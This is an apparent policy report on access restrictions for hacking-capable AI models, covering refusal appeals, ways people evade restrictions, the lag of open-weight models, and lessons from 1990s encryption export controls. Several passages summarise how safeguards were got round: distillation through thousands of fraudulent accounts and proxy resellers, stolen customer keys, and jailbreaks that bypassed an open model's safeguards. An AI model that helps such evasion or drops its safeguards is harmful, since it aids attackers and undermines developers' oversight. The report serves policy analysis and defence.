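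Independent reviewers can reach very different results from a platform's own reviewers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can take a dispute to a certified body outside the company. In the first half of 2025, by the European Commission's count, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People probably take only their strongest complaints that far, so the rate is a poor guide to moderation in general, but it does show that internal review can miss many mistakes. The right covers users of online platforms, a category that probably excludes plain chatbots.

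### A procedure for refusals

A workable procedure could divide the work as follows. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the refusal | The company | At once |
| Human review | Staff who didn't make the first decision | 2 working days for a customer in mid-project, 10 for an applicant |
| Check of a possible match with a government list | The agency that keeps the list | 5 working days |
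| Neutral appeal | A body independent of the company and the agency | 30 days |
| Error rates | The company, with an outside auditor | Every six months |

A useful explanation covers whether the problem was a name, a location, a payment or a request, and whether the company was following its own rule or a government's. Companies often say that explanations help criminals, and banks have had a stronger version of this excuse. US law forbids a bank to reveal that it has reported a customer's suspicious activity, so many banks explained very little. In their statement of 2 September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified that a bank may discuss the transactions behind a report, and may tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't disclose the report. The statement changed no legal requirement, but Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026)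 takes it as a clear signal that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. An AI company could do at least as much, for example by telling a customer that a classifier flagged requests about malware without revealing which phrases triggered it.

Human review is affordable at this scale. Reviewing Anthropic's 52,000 appeals over the six months would cost about $1.6 million if each took half an hour at $60 an hour. The reviewer needs the power to restore access immediately and should see the evidence as well as the automated score.

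The best model for neutral appeals against government lists is probably the United Nations ombudsperson for people on its al-Qaeda and Islamic State sanctions list. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, meets the petitioner and recommends whether to remove the name. A recommendation to remove takes effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or sends the case to the Security Council. Most people who have completed the process have come off the list. An appeal body for AI access would need members with security clearance, because some refusals will rest on secret evidence.

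Appeals can't fix a rule that excludes too many people, so the government should issue general licences alongside such a rule. A general licence lets everyone who meets its conditions go ahead without applying. GitHub's 2021 licence covered only GitHub. The Treasury's General License D-2, expanded during the Iranian protests of 2022, covers any company supplying certain communication tools to Iranians. A restriction on a model could similarly exempt academic research, the upkeep of free software and organisations' security tests of their own systems. Some applicants would lie about their purpose, so the most dangerous models should still require individual approval. Banks often refused payments for medicine to Iran even though licences allowed them, so the licence should also protect companies that rely on it in good faith.

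Published error rates shouldn't depend on who complains. An auditor could draw 1,000 refusals at random and examine each one fully. If 30 were wrong, the error rate would be about 3%, give or take one percentage point, which at Anthropic's volume would mean 29,000 to 58,000 wrongful bans in six months. The auditor should report the rate separately for each country and each type of check, because a low overall rate can hide a rule that wrongly refuses nearly everyone with a particular kind of name.

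## Finding out how much evasion there is

Anthropic banned about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A count like this can rise because more excluded people are trying to get in, or because the company has become better at spotting them. It leaves out everyone who got in unnoticed and what the banned users did next. To learn whether a restriction works, an enforcer has to estimate how many people it missed and how many of the people it stopped found the same help elsewhere.

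### Six ways round a restriction

People excluded from a hosted model can give a false identity, buy access from a reseller, use stolen credentials or sign up through a subsidiary in a permitted country. They can also copy the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation), or switch to an open-weight model.

The largest published case combined false identities, resellers and distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so checking any single account would have found little. Anthropic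 noticed patterns across many accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The developers bought access from commercial proxy services. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so bans on such a network are weak evidence that its customers lost access.

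None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and used its disclosure to argue for them, so its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on copying needs more independent evidence than its account numbers do.

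In late July 2024 Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-2139 was using stolen customer keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, to make illicit images with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. The group had collected the keys from public websites. It also resold access to others, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025). Microsoft sued ten people in December 2024 (ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*) and later identified developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*). Checking customers' identities would not have stopped the group, because every key belonged to a genuine customer.

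Companies can use subsidiaries to get around regional restrictions without deceiving anyone. Chinese companies kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions (Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025)). An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars (also reported in Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025)). This is a rare estimate of how much use passed through one route. It is unclear whether the rule pushed some of these customers towards the proxy services that Anthropic described five months later.

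Switching to an open-weight model is the easiest way to evade restrictions and the hardest to count. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for the restricted Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could still build attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

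Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found similar weaknesses in the previous version. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to develop an exploit when working as an agent.

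### What copied answers are worth

Restricting access to a model would achieve very little if distillation reproduced it completely. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argued that distillation doesn't, and that copied models only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample.

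Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that summer, fits the White House's view better. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on the best answers from Fable. In CAISI's tests on 41 browser flaws, K3 never achieved the most severe kind of attack, while the leading models did so on 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. If so, Anthropic's classifiers may have protected Fable's hacking skills from copying by blocking the answers that Moonshot would have needed for training.

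That explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. Any protection was also brief. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

Closing an account doesn't recover the answers its owner has already collected, so detecting evasion quickly matters more than banning many accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

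In October 2026 Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The institute would first have to define such an attack. A shared definition would make attacks easier to measure, because developers also use distillation legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, and each company now decides which traffic to count as an attack. But voluntary standards wouldn't require companies to publish their counts.

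### Measuring what the checks miss

The most direct way to measure evasion is through test purchases. An independent auditor, with permission from the developer and the government, tries each route around the restrictions a fixed number of times every few months and records how often it succeeds, how long it takes and what it costs. Researchers have studied spam advertisers in the same way, by buying their goods.

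Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an auditor succeeds in 3 of 30 attempts, the true success rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 27%. With 30 successes in 300 attempts, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%. Even 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible with a success rate of nearly 10%. The auditor also has to confirm that the seller delivered the restricted model and not a cheaper one. The test measures only how hard it is for a competent buyer to get access, not how many buyers there are.

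Test purchases also provide a series of prices, which can help show whether enforcement is restricting supply. Dan Werb and colleagues found in 2013 that the American prices of heroin, cocaine and cannabis, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by 80% or more between 1990 and 2007 while seizures generally rose, so drugs weren't becoming scarcer. Similarly, if the price of illicit access to a model jumps after a wave of bans and is back to normal two weeks later, the bans had little lasting effect.

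The price of illicit access can also be a misleading measure of evasion. A reseller using stolen keys pays nothing for the model and can undercut the official price. A fall in price may also mean that buyers have switched to open-weight models, which limit what anyone will pay for illicit access. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A buyer who needs only that level of skill has no reason to pay a reseller more than about $46 for the attempt.

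Comparing verified accounts' share of confirmed misuse with their share of all requests tests the identity checks. Suppose verified accounts send 60% of requests and produce 20% of the misuse. Misuse per request is then six times as high among unverified accounts, so the checks are probably having some effect. If verified accounts also produced 60% of the misuse, the checks would be useless, or thieves would be taking over verified accounts. The comparison makes the checks look more effective than they are if staff monitor verified customers less closely. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often got in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which suggests that it should report figures for such programmes separately.

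Time to detection runs from the first misuse to the day somebody notices it. The five months between Microsoft's discovery of the stolen keys and its lawsuit were the time it took to prepare a case, not the time to detection. Companies' own averages tend to be too short because they leave out misuse that nobody has found. A fairer method is to have authorised testers imitate an evasion campaign on, say, 20 accounts. If the company notices 11 of them within 30 days and never notices the rest, the median is 30 days or less, but an average can't be calculated because nine accounts have no detection date.

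A company can also estimate the number of evaders it has missed, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose the developer flags 600 fraudulent accounts and a cloud provider, working separately, flags 400, with 120 accounts on both lists. The cloud provider found 120 of the developer's 600, or 20%. If it found 20% of all fraudulent accounts, there are about 2,000 in total. Together the companies have found 880, so about 1,120 remain.

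This method works only if the two companies search independently. If both mostly catch careless evaders, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low, so it is best treated as a minimum. Companies could do this now, since Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, but each would have to finish its list before seeing the other's.

### How far open-weight models trail

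None of these measures counts people who no longer need the restricted model. For them, the relevant figure is how many months pass before anyone can download an equally capable one. The strength of foreign encryption products mattered for earlier export controls for the same reason.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US ban on publishing weights would therefore leave the overall lag unchanged unless Chinese developers also stopped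 publishing theirs.

Raschka counts only models that the public can use. For a restriction like Glasswing, it makes more sense to start from the day approved users got the restricted model, and to compare models on the ability that the restriction covers. AISI compares models on hacking, using 70 short tasks from novice to expert level and simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. It gives the networks less weight because it has fewer of them.

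CAISI combines several benchmarks into one scale for overall ability and another for hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a hacking version of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
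|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking, on three harder networks | About 5 months |
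| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

For hacking, estimates of the lag run from four to seven months. AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag shortened and has since stayed about the same. Barry's figure looks longer partly because it seems to count back from October, when GLM-5.3 was already two months old. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the best open-weight model as level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, roughly April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Most of the estimates in the table are shorter than the six to twelve months that Harrigan gave for American companies' lead over other countries.

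The true lag may be longer than the general indexes suggest. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or not, and *How far behind are open models* reports that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI found a similar discrepancy with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. A planner who needs a single number for the lag in hacking skills could reasonably use six months.

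### What a six-month gate buys

The following figures are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a month want to use a restricted model for attacks, and the gate blocks 90% of attempts. After six months, an equally capable model is free to download.

If each person tries once, the gate stops 900 people a month for six months, or 5,400 in all. That is 22.5% of the 24,000 people who want the model over two years. In month nine the company could still truthfully report that it blocks 90% of attempts, although everyone it blocks can download the other model.

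Blocking 90% of attempts is also different from blocking 90% of people. If everyone who is refused keeps trying, up to seven times in all, the share who get in at least once is

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%.

The gate then stops only 48% of people while it matters, and 12% over the two years.

Defenders can use the delay, though. Suppose again that each person tries only once, and that each person who gets a capable model does $50,000 of damage, or $50 million a month without the gate. Suppose also that defenders have the restricted model from the first day and repair the flaws it finds at a steady pace for six months, and that damage falls in proportion to the flaws repaired.

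| Flaws repaired in six months | Damage over two years without the gate | With the gate | Share prevented by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 million | $930 million | 23% |
| 60% | $570 million | $381 million | 33% |
| All | $150 million | $15 million | 90% |

If defenders repair nothing, the gate mostly postpones the damage. If they repair everything in time, a six-month gate prevents the same share of the damage as a permanent one. The last row is optimistic, because new software brings new flaws and some owners never install repairs. Repairs account for most of the improvement down the table, cutting the damage from $1,200 million to $150 million even without a gate.

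Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing gave defenders a head start, citing the more than 10,000 flaws that its partners found. To judge how much this helped, an outsider would need to know how many of those flaws the software's owners had fixed before GLM-5.3 came out.

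## Revising and ending a restriction: the record of encryption controls

Strong encryption is the closest precedent for a restricted AI capability. Honest and dangerous users wanted the same software, and the US government restricted exports of encryption for about fifty years before dropping most of the controls in 2000.

### Why the limit was 40 bits

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a military technology, and American law classed it as a munition and required an export licence for each product and customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* why these rules worked badly for ordinary commerce. A licence took weeks or months, and a company selling through resellers often didn't know who its customers were. Officials could also refuse a sale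 without asking whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

An encryption key of *k* bits, each a one or a zero, has 2^*k* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security that products could get quick export approval if they used either of two RSA algorithms with keys of at most 40 bits.

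A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could try them all in about a month. That was poor protection for personnel records, but it was still a nuisance for the NSA, whose equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marked a message as interesting when few people used it, but if many people used even weak encryption, the recordings would fill the agency's disks.

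The limit soon became outdated. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations.

### What sellers and download sites had to do

Large companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Lotus made separate versions of their products for foreign markets, with the encryption weakened or removed, according to Kehl, Wilson and Bankston's *Doomed to Repeat History* (2015). Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys abroad. Many smaller companies couldn't afford to make two versions and sold the weak one to everybody. Diffie and Landau point out that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and that selling a stronger version at home showed foreign customers they were getting an inferior product. The export controls therefore weakened Americans' security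 too.

From the end of 1996, anyone who posted encryption software online counted as an exporter unless their site checked that the computer requesting it was in the United States or Canada, warned the user about the controls and got the user to acknowledge them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was already asking people to declare that they were American or Canadian citizens or permanent residents before they downloaded Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. But people could make a false declaration in seconds, and one foreign downloader could pass the program on to everyone else.

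The encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its author, Philip Zimmermann, released it in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government didn't challenge it. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program without anyone exporting a file.

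People also got around the limits on commercial software. Exported copies of Netscape's browser still contained the full-strength encryption code, and a free Australian program called Fortify switched it on.

### The loosening from 1996 to 2000

| Date | What exporters could sell |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits, with two approved algorithms |
| Late 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
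| September 1998 | Keys of up to 56 bits, without the promise |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after one government review |
| July 2000 | Nearly all products to the EU and several allies, without a licence |

"Key recovery" meant a third party would keep a spare key for investigators. The US government had tried something similar in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls, but few people bought it. In 1996 the government moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls and let companies export products with longer keys if they agreed to key recovery. Most companies and customers still didn't want key recovery, and the government dropped the condition two years later.

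The new 56-bit limit was already out of date when the US government adopted it. In July 1998, two months before the government lifted export controls on 56-bit keys, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Customers wanted 128-bit encryption, which cost no more to build or run.

Congress and foreign governments added to the pressure. A bill to lift most of the controls had 258 sponsors in the House, a majority, and had passed five committees when the White House announced in September 1999 that it would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that this let the administration avoid a law that would have limited its discretion. In Europe, reports that the United States was intercepting commercial communications made governments more supportive of strong encryption, and the EU freed trade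 in it among its members and close partners in June 2000. The United States matched the change a month later.

### Foreign products and lost sales

Opponents of the controls relied heavily on counts of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobbying group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the study. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, definitely used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard, though a buyer who wanted stronger encryption needed only one of them.

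In 2016 Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products in 55 countries. Of these, 546 were foreign, down from 805 in the earlier count. They attribute the fall to the internet, which lets customers everywhere download the same few products. Both counts are minimums. The 2016 survey also judged quality largely from marketing material, which would be a poor way to judge an AI model.

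Neither survey counted users. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that customers couldn't tell how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labelled as stronger.

American companies may also have lost sales of products other than encryption. The German company Brokat offered stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half of Europe's internet banking market. At most a tenth of its revenue came from encryption, and the rest came from banking software that American companies might otherwise have sold. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range shows how rough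 the forecast was, and nobody could test it because the rules changed within two years.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. He argued that requiring him to get a licence first was a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. He won in the district court and, in May 1999, before a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in California. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government's new rules gave the government grounds to argue that the dispute was moot.

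Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued over the export controls because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. He lost in 1998, when a judge held that source code was mainly functional, like a device. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and it sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new export rules.

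The Supreme Court therefore never decided whether export licences for code were constitutional. Similarly, no judge ruled on the June 2026 order before Commerce lifted it. The two rulings would help someone publishing a program that controls a model, but probably not someone publishing the model's weights, because people don't read weights to learn ideas. For a hosted model, the better argument concerns the model's answers, as Legion claimed.

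### What the agencies gained

The intelligence agencies argue that the controls delayed the widespread use of strong encryption. They needed most foreign messages to stay readable, which didn't require keeping strong encryption from everyone, because most people use whatever security their software comes with. PGP was free from 1991, but few people installed it. Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

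The controls don't deserve all the credit, since few civilians wanted encryption for most of those years. The agencies' evidence is also secret. The best outside judgement probably came from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. Its panel of 16 experts, 13 of them with security clearances, published an 18-month study in 1996. It concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and recommended loosening the controls gradually without abolishing them.

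Controls that only discourage casual users are much less useful for an AI model with hacking skills than they were for encryption. The NSA benefited whenever an ordinary person didn't bother to install PGP, but a restriction on hacking has to stop the few people willing to go to some trouble, the kind who would have installed PGP anyway.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

The controls did harm that nobody measured until 15 years after they ended. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, designers included weak "export-grade" methods so that exported software could make these connections too. These methods used 512-bit public keys. Public keys need to be much longer than the keys described so far, and by 2015 an attacker could break a 512-bit one in hours.

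In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack in which someone on the same network, such as public Wi-Fi, tricks a vulnerable browser and website into using export-grade encryption. The attacker then breaks the key and can read passwords. Computer scientists at the University of Michigan (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted export-grade encryption, as did 9.6% of the million most popular sites. These figures measure how many were vulnerable, not how many connections were broken. A list of vulnerable sites a week later included those of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

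The share of vulnerable sites soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), most of the affected sites appeared to belong to content distribution networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver other firms' websites, so a few intermediaries could fix most of the problem at once.

Two months later Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described Logjam, a similar attack on another method of agreeing on keys. It worked against 8.4% of secure sites among the top million. The method relies on a large prime number, and 92% of the vulnerable sites used one of the same two primes. After a week of calculation on one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Apache's developers added the more common prime to their web server software in 2005, five years after the export limit ended. By 2016 about 1% of servers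 still supported the weak method, according to Threatpost.

### What remains of the controls

According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the 2000 rules still required a technical review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Later changes removed much of this, and most companies now classify their own products. Since 2021, makers of ordinary mass-market software haven't had to send the government a yearly report, and open-source developers have had to notify it only if they use non-standard cryptography.

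App developers encounter the encryption export rules through Apple. Its servers are in the United States, so distributing an app abroad counts as an export, and Apple asks whether the app uses encryption. An app that relies only on the phone's built-in encryption to connect to a website normally needs no documents, but an app with its own proprietary encryption method does.

If two million apps each took ten minutes of a developer's time a year, at $60 an hour, the routine would cost about $20 million, a small sum for an industry of this size. In return, the government can hold somebody responsible for a false answer and keeps some control over sales of specialised products to foreign states. The routine stops almost nobody from using strong encryption, and Commerce no longer intends it to.

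### How far the precedent fits AI models

| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can users keep a copy? | Yes | No, only its answers | Yes |
| Who can supply it? | In 1999, at least 512 foreign makers and distributors | A few developers and the platforms that sell their models | A few developers at first, then anyone with the file |
| How hard is it to make another? | A skilled programmer with a textbook could do it | It takes a great deal of computing power | Copying takes minutes |
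| Can the government withdraw it? | No | Yes, within hours in June 2026 | No |
| Whom must the restriction stop? | Most users | A few attackers | A few attackers |

The encryption precedent fits open-weight models well but hosted models less well, because an order to one developer can withdraw a hosted model everywhere, whereas no order could have recalled PGP. The number of suppliers also matters less than it did for encryption, because a single published model of equal ability can end any advantage from a restriction. The United States has already repealed its short-lived control on the weights of closed models.

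AI thresholds become outdated much faster than the 40-bit limit did. If computers double in speed every 18 months, the longest permitted key must gain one bit in that time to stay as hard to break. From 1992 to 2000, that rate would have made a 40-bit key about 40 times easier to find, cutting the time a personal computer needed from a month to 18 hours.

For AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 40-fold in about 17 months. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a score is new, but less than fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of fivefold to tenfold a year.

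An attack that costs $1,000 in computing on the day a model appears would cost about $280 after six months and $77 after a year if costs fell 13-fold a year, or about $450 and $200 if they fell fivefold. These rates are estimated mostly from tests of mathematics, science and similar skills, so the cost of hacking may fall at a different rate. But even the slower rate would make a price or performance limit written this year misleading by next year.

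### Setting review dates, thresholds and expiry

A government should hold its first review of a restriction before anyone can download an equally capable model. Most estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking ability, so that review should come about four months after approved users get the restricted model. The restriction could then expire at six months unless officials renew it with written findings, based on tests, that no downloadable model matches the restricted one. The 40-bit encryption limit had no scheduled review like this, and it lasted until industry and Congress were strong enough to change it.

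Officials should need unusually strong evidence to continue a restriction beyond a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less. That finding concerns general ability, and small models may lag further in hacking. Tests showing such a lag would justify renewing the restriction.

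Thresholds should describe what a model can do compared with what is freely available. A training-compute threshold is easier to write into a rule, but it becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to cover equally capable models. By then it would apply to many more developers, while defenders would have repaired some of the flaws that such models could exploit. Compute is therefore useful for choosing which models to test, but restrictions should depend on the test results.

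The section of the Export Control Reform Act that Lutnick cited in June requires officials to consider foreign development of an emerging technology and whether a control would limit its spread, which the old munitions rules did not require. Officials should publish their conclusions, even if they keep the tests secret, and they shouldn't offer to loosen a restriction in exchange for something else. The attempt to trade longer encryption keys for key recovery delayed the loosening of encryption controls by two years and produced almost no key recovery.

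A restriction with a fixed end date may expire while the danger remains. Officials can be allowed to renew it, but they may then do so out of habit or keep the restriction in place under another law. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the Commerce Department's controls, expired in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. A sunset clause should therefore bar the government from reimposing the same restriction under a different law without new findings.

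Ending a restriction should also include a deadline for dismantling it. The developer of a hosted model can remove a block from its own servers in a day, but cloud platforms and resellers may have built the rule into their software, as Apache's developers did with the export-grade prime. They may also hold passport scans, lists of refused customers and stored prompts. The order should specify who deletes each of these and by when, and an auditor should check afterwards, much as the Michigan researchers scanned for the old ciphers.
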